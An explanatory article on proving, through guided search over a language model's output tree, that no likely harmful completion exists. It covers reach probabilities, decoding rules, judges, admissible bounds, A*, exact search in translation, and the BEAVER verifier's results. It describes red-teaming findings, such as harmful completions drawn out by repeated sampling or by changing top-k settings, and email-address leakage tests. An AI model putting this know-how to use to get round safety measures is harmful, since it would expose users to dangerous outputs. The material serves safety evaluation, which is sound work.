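# When guided search over a language model's outputs can prove that no likely harmful completion exists

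## What does it mean to show that no harmful completion exists?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. With a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, this usually involves sending prompts that might draw out something harmful, such as weapon-making instructions or a stranger's private address, and reading the responses. Researchers mostly summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found such a rate in 66 of them.

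A rate of zero is harder to interpret than a rate above zero, where anyone can look at the harmful response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, because bugs often evade detection. Clean results are still some evidence of low risk, and Kaur (2026) calculates how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, but the evidence gets weaker as the harm gets rarer.

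Language models add a complication because the same prompt can produce a different response every time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% drew at least one.

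This difficulty predates language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying every pair of inputs would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only sample a negligible fraction of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He proposed reasoning from the circuit's internal structure instead.

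A search over a language model's outputs can use the probabilities from which the model generates text. Anyone with the model's weights can compute how likely it is to give a particular response to a given prompt, without sampling that response. A program can then search through the possible responses in an order set by some score, perhaps ruling out whole groups of them without checking each one. If the search finds no harmful response, when does that prove that no likely one exists?

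### The output tree

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. A decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the decoder picks a special end token. Most systems also cap the length at L tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for computing guaranteed bounds on a model's behaviour, treats a response that hits the cap as complete, so the number of possible responses is finite.

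All the possible responses to one prompt form a tree. At the root, nothing has been written yet. The root has one branch for each possible first token, each of those branches splits again for the second token, and so on. A node is a prefix, the first tokens of a possible response. A leaf is a completion, a response that has ended. The tree grows quickly. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives up to 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, paths of just 20 tokens.

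Every node has a reach probability μ, the probability that the model generates exactly those tokens in that order. For a sequence s made of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ it is a product:

μ(s) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the next-token probabilities determine the probability of every sequence, and vice versa.

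No factor in the product can exceed 1, so adding a token can only lower μ or leave it unchanged. If a prefix has a reach probability of 0.02, every completion that begins with it has a probability of at most 0.02. For the same reason, long responses tend to have low probabilities, even when they are ordinary. If the model gives each token a fairly high probability of 0.9, a particular 20-token response has a probability of about 0.12, and a particular 200-token response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

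### Decoding rules

The reach probability depends on the decoder as well as the model. Aboulalaâ separates two steps that most accounts combine. The decoder first transforms the next-token distribution, then draws a token from it. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most likely token instead of drawing at random. The tree then shrinks to one path with probability 1, so a tester who wants to know whether the model can answer harmfully has only one response to read. Most deployed chatbots draw at random, after transforming the distribution in one or more of three ways.

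The decoder divides all the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens, whose probabilities at T = 1 are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 0.869 and the last falls to 0.001, while at T = 2 they are 0.453 and 0.079. A low temperature makes the model more predictable, but it never reduces any token's probability to exactly zero.

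Top-k and top-p decoding do set some tokens' probabilities to zero. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2, the probabilities in the example above become 0.759 and 0.241. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three tokens in the example, because the first two sum to only 0.839.

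Truncation of this kind removes branches from the tree and makes the remaining ones more likely, so a completion can be impossible under one rule and fairly likely under another. Default settings also differ between models. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lists the defaults for eight models. Llama 3.1, for instance, uses top-p 0.9 and temperature 0.6, while Gemma 3 uses top-p 0.95, top-k 64 and temperature 1.0. Lin and colleagues built a search program called Boa and ran it on 128 harmful prompts against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It found harmful completions for 24% of the prompts under the default rule and for more than 90% under top-k with k set to 5, 10 or 20. A proof that no harmful completion exists under the default settings would therefore not apply once a user changed one of those settings.

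### The judge

The judge is the fixed procedure that labels each finished completion harmful or harmless. Wan and colleagues found that 39 of the 76 papers they examined used trained classifiers as judges, 35 used prompted language models, 14 used lists of refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators. Many papers combined several of these.

These judges can label the same response differently. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, writes a joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. Checking the response against a list of refusal phrases labels it a successful attack because it contains no refusal. Classifiers label it differently depending on whether their categories of harm include misinformation, and a human reader may well judge it harmless.

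A search needs the judge to give the same label every time it reads the same text. This is the only requirement Wadhwa and colleagues place on the judge, which can be anything from a string match to a language model run deterministically. A consistent judge gives "harmful" an exact meaning during the search, but it can still mislabel text, and any mistakes carry over into the proof.

### Existence and mass

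Once the model, prompt, decoding rule and judge are fixed, we can ask two easily confused questions about harmful completions.

The existence question concerns single completions. The tester picks a likelihood threshold τ and wants to know whether there is any completion c that the judge labels harmful and for which μ(c) ≥ τ. Lin and colleagues call a version of this the jailbreak oracle problem. The mass question concerns all the harmful completions together, however unlikely each one is. Their total probability is the harm mass H:

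H = sum of μ(c) over every completion c that the judge labels harmful

H is the chance that one random response to the prompt is harmful. Angell and colleagues estimate H, and Wadhwa and colleagues put bounds on 1 − H, the total probability of acceptable responses.

A toy tree shows how much the answers can differ. The model has three possible first words, and each continuation after them counts as a single step. The decoder samples at temperature 1 with no truncation.

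| First word | Continuation | μ of the completion | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (0.90) | plain refusal | 0.89 | harmless |
| | harmful turn after the refusal | 0.006 | harmful |
| | harmless turn after the refusal | 0.004 | harmless |
| "Sure" (0.08) | harmful answer | 0.03 | harmful |
| | harmless answer | 0.05 | harmless |
| "Well" (0.02) | four different harmful answers | 0.004 each | harmful |
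| | harmless answer | 0.004 | harmless |

The harm mass H is 0.006 + 0.03 + 4 × 0.004 = 0.052, so about one response in nineteen is harmful. At τ = 0.05, no harmful completion exists even though H is larger than τ, because the likeliest one, the harmful answer under "Sure", has probability 0.03. At τ = 0.01, that answer qualifies, so a harmful completion does exist for the same model.

If H is below τ, no harmful completion can have probability τ or more, because that completion alone would contribute at least τ to the total. The converse is false because harm can be spread across many unlikely completions. The four answers under "Well" might be four wordings of the same advice, each too unlikely to cross the threshold by itself. Real models can reword a response in far more ways. A thousand harmful paraphrases with probability 0.0004 each would make 40% of responses harmful, but a search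 at τ = 0.001 would find none of them.

Changing the decoding rule changes both answers. Top-p decoding at 0.9 would keep only "Sorry" as the first word, because its probability alone reaches 0.90. It would then keep only the plain refusal, so H would drop to zero. Top-k decoding with k = 2 would remove "Well" but keep "Sure". The harmful answer beginning with "Sure" would then have a probability of about 0.031, and H would be about 0.037.

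Evidence from real models also suggests that a model can refuse and still assign probability to harmful completions. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) studied four models that gave no harmful answers to 100 requests under greedy decoding. They summed the harmful probability in a truncated version of each model's output tree, and the totals ranged from 0.004 to 0.211, about a fiftyfold difference. These totals do not settle whether a harmful completion exists at any particular τ. A prompt with a harm mass of 0.211 could have one harmful completion that accounts for nearly all of it, or ten thousand with a probability of about 0.00002 each.

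Mass is the more useful quantity for a company that wants to know how often its product will cause harm. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce an average of one harmful output a day, whether or not the outputs share a wording. Existence is more useful when the harm lies in one particular string, such as an email address, which can hardly be paraphrased. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, test whether models give out email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's messages, in responses of at most 16 tokens.

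Because μ shrinks with every token, a fixed τ excludes many long answers simply for being long. Lin and colleagues instead lower the threshold as the response grows, in proportion to the typical probability of a text of that length. This treats long answers more fairly, but the threshold no longer corresponds to one fixed probability. A fixed τ gives a simpler guarantee, that no single harmful completion has a probability of τ or more, but it covers fewer of the long answers a model might give.

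### Three ways a search can end

A search for a harmful completion at a given τ can end by finding a witness, which is a completion with μ of at least τ that the judge has confirmed is harmful. It can close, meaning that every branch has either gone to the judge or been dropped for a valid reason. Or it can run out of time with branches still open. Lin and colleagues call their outcomes Sat, Unsat and Timeout, but their Unsat requires only evidence of "sufficient exploration", which is weaker than closure.

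All three outcomes can happen on the toy tree. At τ = 0.01, a search that opens "Sure" finds the harmful answer at 0.03 and stops with a witness. At τ = 0.05, the search can prove that no harmful completion reaches the threshold after sending only two completions to the judge, the plain refusal at 0.89 and the harmless answer at 0.05. It can drop "Well" without opening it, since no completion under a node of 0.02 can reach 0.05, and the other completions under "Sorry" and "Sure" also fall below the threshold. If time runs out when the search has opened only "Sorry", the result is inconclusive, because "Sure" still holds 0.08, enough for a harmful completion that reaches the threshold. No such completion exists, but the search would have to open "Sure" to show that.

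A witness is easy to check. Anyone with the same model, prompt and decoding rule can multiply the completion's token probabilities, compare the product with τ and run the judge once. A poor guiding score or a bug in the search program does not invalidate a witness that passes this check, because the check does not depend on how the search found it.

The claim that no harmful completion exists covers every completion in the tree, so the evidence for it is a record of the whole search, with a reason for each branch left unread, whereas a single example is enough to show that a harmful completion does exist. The same imbalance appears in SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. If a solver finds such values, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If there are none, the solver has to supply a proof, which can be exponentially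 larger than the formula (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*). The largest proofs at recent solver competitions are reaching terabytes (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024, *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*).

For a language model, most of that record will consist of discarded branches, because no search can read 10⁹⁴ responses. To discard a branch, the search needs an admissible bound below τ, meaning a number that is never lower than the probability of the most likely harmful completion in the branch. The toy search at τ = 0.05 used the reach probability as the bound every time. If it had instead discarded "Sure" because the word seemed harmless, its answer at τ = 0.05 would have been correct only by luck, and at τ = 0.01 the same shortcut would have discarded the only witness.

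## When can a search discard a branch without losing the guarantee?

An admissible bound has to satisfy a simple inequality. Let M(s) be the probability of the most likely harmful completion that begins with the prefix s, or zero if there is none. An admissible bound U never falls below it:

U(s) ≥ M(s) for every prefix s

The search may discard s only if U(s) < τ.

Computing M(s) would mean searching everything below s, so the search uses an upper bound U(s), which can be much easier to compute and does not have to be accurate. If U(s) is far above M(s), the search may take longer because it opens a branch it could have skipped. But if U(s) is below M(s) for even one prefix, the search may discard the completion it was looking for.

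### Why the condition is enough

Suppose a search has closed without a witness, but there is a harmful completion c with μ(c) ≥ τ. Follow the path from the root of the tree to c, and let s be the last node on that path that the search put in its queue of open nodes. There must be such a node, because the search starts with the root in the queue. Since the search closed, it did one of these things with s:

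- It sent s to the judge. Then s is c itself, the judge labelled it harmful, and the search had a witness after all.
- It expanded s. Then it put the next node on the path in the queue, so s was not the last one.
- It discarded s. Then U(s) < τ. But c begins with s, so U(s) ≥ M(s) ≥ μ(c) ≥ τ.

All of these are contradictions, so c does not exist.

For the proof to hold, the search must also add every child with positive probability when it expands a prefix. A program that looks at only the 100 most likely next tokens breaks this requirement, unless the decoder also drops the other tokens or the program checks that adding any of them gives a prefix with probability below τ.

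The search must send every completion whose probability is at least τ to the judge, unless a valid bound rules it out. In the toy tree, a search that skipped all responses opening with an apology would miss the completion that turns harmful after the refusal. That completion has a probability of 0.006, which is above the threshold when τ = 0.005.

The search must also be able to run out of nodes, which the length cap L ensures by making the tree finite. Without a cap, a model could repeat a phrase forever with token probabilities so close to 1 that their product never dropped below τ.

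### A* search

The same argument appeared in work on finding routes. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* (pronounced "A-star"), an algorithm that looks for the lowest-cost path through a network. For each node n it reaches, A* adds g(n), the cost of the best path found so far from the start to n, and h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal, now usually called the heuristic. A* repeatedly expands the open node with the lowest total and stops when that node is a goal.

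Hart and colleagues proved that A* always finds a shortest path if the estimate h never exceeds the true remaining distance. Their example is the straight-line distance to the destination on a road map, which is never too high because no road is shorter than the straight line. Suppose A* were about to stop at a goal it had reached by a longer path than necessary. Some node on a shortest path would still be open, and its estimated total could not exceed the length of that path, so A* would have expanded that node instead. In the 1968 paper, "admissible" describes an algorithm with this guarantee, but later writers apply the word to the heuristic.

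Logarithms turn the output tree into a map of this kind. Let each token cost −log of its probability, so that likely tokens are cheap. Multiplying probabilities then becomes adding costs, and the cost of reaching a prefix is −log μ(s). The goals are the harmful completions, and the threshold τ becomes a budget of −log τ. A heuristic h(s) for the remaining cost corresponds to the bound

U(s) = μ(s) × e^(−h(s))

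So if h never overestimates the remaining cost, U never underestimates the probability. The direction is easy to get wrong because the safe error is to estimate too low for cost but too high for probability.

In the toy tree, "Sure" has a negative log-probability of 2.53, using natural logarithms, and the harmful answer after it adds 0.98, for a total of 3.51. At τ = 0.05 the limit is 3.00, so the harmful answer exceeds it. A heuristic of 0.6 for "Sure" is admissible because it is below 0.98, and it brings the estimated total to 3.13, so the search can discard "Sure" without expanding it. At τ = 0.01 the limit rises to 4.61, and the harmful answer falls within it. A heuristic of 2.5 would be an overestimate that brings the estimated total to 5.03, and the search would discard the only witness.

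The original proof by Hart and colleagues assumed that every step adds at least some fixed positive amount to a path's cost, so that an infinite path would have infinite cost. The length cap matters because tokens have no such minimum. For example, a token with a probability of 0.9999 adds only 0.0001.

Speech recognition researchers have used A* with an estimate that was nearly a bound but not quite one. In *Recognition Performance of a Structured Language Model*, Chelba and Jelinek searched a prefix tree of possible transcriptions of telephone conversations for the one that scored highest under a slower but better language model. Because they were maximising a score, they needed an overestimate of what the rest of each sentence could add. They took a faster model's score for the remaining words and added a fixed bonus per word, to allow for the better model scoring them higher.

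The bonus gives a true overestimate only if it covers the difference between the two models at every word. Chelba and Jelinek instead suggested the average difference as a guide to its size. They also limited the queue to 30 entries. They checked the output for each of 2,427 test sentences against a list of the faster model's best candidates. For 585 sentences, the search had returned a transcription that scored lower than one on the list. In 310 of these, or about one in eight of all test sentences, the bonus had been too small. In the other 275, the higher-scoring transcription had dropped out of the full queue. The check could not detect a higher-scoring transcription that was missing from the list.

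### Two bounds for harmful text

The reach probability μ(s) is itself an admissible bound, because no completion can be more likely than its own prefix. Using it corresponds to setting h = 0 in A*, which Hart and colleagues describe as assuming that any open node might be arbitrarily close to a goal. Here it means assuming the model might be about to finish a harmful response with near certainty.

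μ(s) does not depend on the judge, so the opening of a polite refusal and the opening of a bomb recipe get the same bound if they are equally likely. The verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built always expands the open prefix with the largest reach probability, μ(s), and its bounds on the model's behaviour are valid after every step. However, a search that uses μ(s) alone has to expand a lot of likely, harmless text.

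A tighter bound takes harm into account. Let P(harm | s) be the exact probability that a response is harmful, given that it begins with s. Multiplying it by μ(s) gives the total probability of all the harmful completions below s. A sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as its largest term, so this total is at least M(s). It is also at most μ(s), because P(harm | s) cannot exceed 1:

M(s) ≤ μ(s) × P(harm | s) ≤ μ(s)

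For the toy tree, the values are:

| Prefix | μ(s) | Probability of harm given s | Product of the two | M(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.0067 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| "Sure" | 0.08 | 0.375 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| "Well" | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

At τ = 0.05, the search that used μ(s) had to open "Sorry" and "Sure". A search that uses the product opens only the root, because all three first words have bounds below 0.05. It finishes without sending anything to the judge.

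The product can still be much larger than M(s) when harm is spread over many wordings. "Well" has a product of 0.016, although none of its four harmful answers has a probability above 0.004, so a search at τ = 0.01 would have to open "Well" to rule it out. If the thousand paraphrases from the earlier example shared a prefix, its product would be 0.4, and a search at τ = 0.001 would have to keep splitting the group until each part's product fell below the threshold.

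Computing P(harm | s) exactly requires adding up the probabilities of the harmful completions below s, so a practical program has to estimate it. At the root, P(harm | s) is the harm mass H. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) derives the same product in logarithmic form for text with any desired attribute, such as a given length. It then replaces the exact probability with a trained classifier's output and describes the resulting search as approximate.

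The inequality can fail when the search uses an estimate. If a classifier gave "Sure" a 0.1 chance of harm instead of 0.375, the product would be 0.008, and a search at τ = 0.01 would discard the witness. *Learning to Bound* (2026), which trains a neural network to predict upper bounds for searches over probabilistic models, requires the bounds to be valid because an invalid bound makes the search incorrect. Whether a learned harm score can meet that requirement on unfinished text is a separate, difficult question.

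For some targets, a program can show that M(s) is exactly zero. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a search for outputs that copy a passage of training text with at most a set number of mismatched tokens. Later tokens cannot undo a mismatch, so the search can discard a prefix once it exceeds that number, however likely the prefix is.

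A program that has several admissible bounds for the same prefix can use whichever is smallest, since M(s) is below all of them.

### Ordering and discarding

A search can also use a score to decide which open prefix to expand next. The proof above does not depend on the order of expansion, so a closed search remains correct even if the score is random or comes from a poor classifier. A bad score may, however, delay finding a witness.

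For the same reason, a good ordering score cannot shorten a proof that no witness exists. With τ and U fixed, a search that proves this must expand every unfinished prefix whose own bound and ancestors' bounds are all at least τ, and those prefixes are the same in every order. Ordering can shorten the search only when a witness exists. On the toy tree at τ = 0.01, a search that expands "Sure" first and tries its harmful answer first calls the judge once, while a search that works through "Sorry" first must also judge the plain refusal.

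Once the program limits the size of its queue, the ordering score determines which branches it discards. Beam search, a common way of looking for likely text, has such a limit by design. It extends prefixes one token at a time, keeps the k best of each length and drops the rest without checking that their bounds are below any threshold. On the toy tree with k = 1, it keeps "Sorry" and drops "Sure" without exploring its continuations. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, describe beam search as a search with a non-admissible heuristic, because it ranks partial translations with little or no regard to how likely their continuations are.

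Even an admissible heuristic can cause errors when the queue is limited. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) treats A* and beam search as two settings of one algorithm. The algorithm is A* when the heuristic is admissible and the number of prefixes is unlimited. If the number is limited, a heuristic that greatly overestimates one path's score can push better paths out of the queue. The estimate is still a valid bound, but the algorithm now drops paths because others have higher bounds, even when their own bounds aren't low.

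Meister and colleagues tested this with a scoring rule that gives translations a bonus for length. They could calculate the most that the bonus might still add to any unfinished translation's score. When they used this maximum only to decide when to stop, the algorithm was guaranteed to return the same translation as ordinary beam search with the same scoring rule. When they added it to the score that ranked the queue, the algorithm missed that translation in a large percentage of cases.

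A program with a limited queue can report its result accurately if it records the prefixes it drops. If any dropped prefix has a bound of τ or more, that prefix remains unresolved and the search has not closed. The near-verbatim extraction study does something similar for total probability by including the probability of the cut branches in its upper bound. This bound is valid, but it was often too loose to be informative, because the cut branches could hold a lot of probability even when the search had found no near-copy.

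### Exact search in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have run searches with this kind of guarantee on real neural networks. A neural translation system writes its output token by token, so the possible translations of a sentence form an output tree. Beam search is the standard way to look for the most likely translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wanted to know how often beam search failed to find it. Earlier studies had no exact method to compare beam search with.

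A search for the single most likely output has no fixed τ, so it can use the probability of the most likely complete output found so far as its threshold. This is called branch-and-bound. *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models* (2025) gives the general rule that a search can discard a branch if its upper bound is lower than another branch's lower bound.

Stahlberg and Byrne first ran an ordinary beam search and used the log probability of its translation as their starting threshold. They then searched the tree depth-first, following one path down before turning to the next, and abandoned each path once their bound, the path's log probability log μ(s), fell below the threshold. Whenever they found a more likely complete translation, they raised the threshold to match it.

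At every node they tried the end token first, because finding a complete translation early raises the threshold sooner and lets the search discard more branches. They note that the order in which the search tries tokens affects its speed but not its correctness. Order affects speed more here than in a search with a fixed threshold τ.

They ran the exact search on 2,169 English sentences that a standard neural system was translating into German. Beam search with k = 10 had missed the most likely translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and raising k to 100 lowered this only to 53.6%. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely output was empty, containing only the end token. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Other systems had the same problem to different degrees. In the best one,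 the most likely output was empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, so that long translations are not at a disadvantage, breaks the bound because the average can rise as tokens are added. A first token with probability 0.1 has a log probability of −2.30. If the next token has probability 0.9, the total falls to −2.41, but the average rises to −1.20. A search that dropped the first token for its low average would miss this better-scoring continuation. Stahlberg and Byrne solved this by keeping a separate threshold for each possible length, which made the search considerably slower. They gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, and the results cover just under half of the test set.

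With the length-adjusted threshold that Lin and colleagues use for jailbreaks, a search must compare U(s) with the lowest threshold that applies to any completion of s to keep the guarantee. A short prefix can fall below the threshold for short responses and still lead to a long response that meets the lower threshold for its length.

Later work mostly accepted the finding but disagreed about its cause. Training may be partly responsible. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points to label smoothing, a common technique that deliberately lowers the probability of each correct token by about five percentage points. Over a long sentence these reductions multiply, until the empty translation is more probable than the full one. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, studied why beam search does better despite its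 errors. They found that it favours text in which information is spread evenly, and that this evenness correlates strongly with translation quality.

A model's most likely output can still be very rare. Eikema and Aziz questioned whether that output is a good guide to the model's behavior. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from systems for several language pairs. For most sentences no empty translation appeared, and where one did, it appeared about 1.2 times on average.

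Yoshida and colleagues explain how a bad output can be the most likely one even in a perfectly trained model. They imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and training data in which a small share of the examples are replaced by one of ten bad outputs. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most likely one if the share exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Similarly, a harmful string with one fixed wording can be more likely than any single harmless response, even if the model almost never produces it.

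Yoshida and colleagues also ran the exact search on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, using 1,000 prompts. The most likely response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on instructions and conversations, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

An exact search finishes much sooner when the probabilities are concentrated on a few outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction, which has fewer reasonable answers. Within 1,000 evaluations of the model, their search found and verified the most likely output for nearly all the grammar sentences but only about half of the translations. It finished on every sentence within a million evaluations. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological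 Inflection* (2021) reports that exact search was also quick for producing inflected forms of words, again because the probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs.

These results show that a search using only μ(s) can close on real models, but the translation searches could also raise their threshold with any complete output, so finding a likely empty translation let them discard everything less likely. In a search for harm, finding a likely refusal leaves the threshold at τ and doesn't let the search discard any branches. This holds in the toy tree even though the plain refusal has a probability of 0.89.

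Yoshida and colleagues met a similar problem when they excluded empty outputs by searching for the most likely translation of a given length. For one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about 0.0004, while the most likely 12-token translation, which was fluent and accurate, had a probability of about 0.00007. Because the targets were so much less probable, the search had to follow each path further before discarding it, and the researchers limited these experiments to outputs of 12 tokens or fewer.

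## What does it cost to finish the search using probability alone?

Forward passes account for most of the compute a search uses. In each pass, the model processes the prompt and one prefix and outputs a probability for every possible next token, so expanding a prefix takes one pass. BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, has no harm score and bounds each prefix only by its reach probability μ(s), so the number of passes it needs is a baseline for any search that uses more information.

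### How BEAVER works

BEAVER stores the part of the output tree it has explored in a trie, a data structure in which texts with the same opening share a path. Each node holds a prefix and its reach probability. The leaves of the trie, which are unexpanded prefixes and finished completions, form the frontier. At the start the trie contains only the empty root, with probability 1. BEAVER then repeats three steps:

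- It selects the most probable leaf that it has not yet resolved.
- If the leaf is an unfinished prefix, it runs a forward pass and adds a child for each possible next token. If the leaf is a completion, it sends it to the judge, which takes no forward pass.
- It updates a lower and an upper bound on the total probability of acceptable responses.

The lower bound is the total probability of the completions that the judge has accepted so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. Subtracting both from 1 gives bounds on the harm mass:

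harmful mass found so far ≤ H ≤ harmful mass found so far + unresolved mass

Expanding a prefix changes neither bound, because the children's probabilities add up to the parent's. The gap narrows only when the judge labels something. On the toy tree from earlier, BEAVER finds the exact harm mass in four passes:

| Pass | Prefix expanded | Completions judged next | Bounds on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet | none | 0 to 1 |
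| 2 | "Sorry" | plain refusal (0.89) | 0 to 0.11 |
| 3 | "Sure" | harmless answer (0.05), harmful answer (0.03) | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | "Well" | the seven that remain | 0.052 to 0.052 |

BEAVER can also stop earlier, once no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, which plays the role of τ. By then it has judged every completion more probable than τ, so if all of them were harmless, no harmful completion above τ exists. On the toy tree at τ = 0.04, it would stop after three passes without finding a witness.

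The leaves it had not resolved by then would have a total probability of 0.06. The existence search can discard them because each has a probability below τ. They remain unresolved for the mass question, so H could be anywhere between 0 and 0.06.

### The limit of L/τ passes

Two different prefixes of the same length can't both begin the same response, so the reach probabilities of all the ten-token prefixes, for example, add up to at most 1. Fewer than 1/τ of them can each be above τ. Under a length cap of L tokens, the prefixes that BEAVER might expand have between 0 and L − 1 tokens, which makes L different lengths. This gives

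number of forward passes < L/τ

For τ = 10⁻⁴ and L = 200, the search finishes in fewer than 2 million passes. The probabilities of all completions sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ completions can have a probability above τ, and at most 10,000 go to the judge. Neither limit depends on the vocabulary size, even though the tree may have 10⁹⁴ paths.

The same counting argument appears in work on probabilistic finite automata, which generate text by moving at random between a fixed number of states. *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) uses it to find an automaton's most probable string. The search needs no length cap because the paper proves that a string with probability p from an automaton with n states has at most (n + 1)²/p symbols. This result also gives a second upper bound for each prefix, and the search uses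 the smaller of the two. Its running time is polynomial in 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable string. De la Higuera and Oncina tested the search on 480 random automata and had to discard 16, because the most probable string was so improbable that the queue became too large.

Language models come with no such rule about length, so the cap L has to do this job.

### Why a better order does not help

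Wadhwa and colleagues proved that BEAVER's order reaches a given tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes. Their proof compares BEAVER with all verifiers that start from an empty trie and expand one prefix per pass.

For any fixed bound, every search that closes must expand the same set of prefixes. Here, that set is the prefixes with μ above τ. BEAVER expands prefixes in descending order of probability, so it expands only these.

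The proof doesn't depend on the judge, so sorting prefixes by harm can't speed up a negative answer for a general judge. If the search stopped before expanding even one innocent-looking prefix with probability above τ, the model might be nearly certain to end its response there, and the judge might label that response harmful.

Only a verifier that knows enough about the judge to have a tighter bound than μ(s) can do better.

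The theorem also measures progress by the probability of the most probable unresolved prefix, not by the total unresolved probability. For example, one prefix might have probability 0.5 and split into thousands of continuations, while another has probability 0.4 and always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the 0.5 prefix first and resolves almost nothing. A verifier that started with the 0.4 prefix would resolve 0.4 of the probability in one pass.

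### Results on five models

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and each prompt included instructions that pressed the model to comply.

- **Privacy.** The model sees five people's names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, then a sixth name. The judge labels a response harmful if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
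- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ file that breaks off just before a vulnerable line. The judge is a set of rules that match insecure code patterns. Responses have at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence. The judge labels the response harmful if a classifier called Detoxify gives any part of it, read from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Responses have at most 32 tokens.

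The tolerance was 0.01 for privacy and 0.001 for the other two tasks, and the budgets were 500 and 2,500 passes per prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the bounds prove that H is above 0.1, and safe if they prove that acceptable responses have a total probability of at least 0.9. All other prompts are open. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

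| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

"Safe" is a weak label here, since a model could give out a real person's email address in one response out of eleven and still count as safe on that prompt. You also can't tell from the label whether a likely harmful completion exists, because a safe prompt could have a single harmful completion with a probability of 0.09.

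Across the five models, 6% of the privacy prompts, 46% of the code prompts and 21% of the toxicity prompts stayed open. A larger budget would not have settled most of them at the same tolerance. BEAVER ran out of passes on only 126 code prompts, while 694 stayed open. So on at least 568 code prompts, it finished its search to a tolerance of 0.001 without establishing whether H was above or below 0.1.

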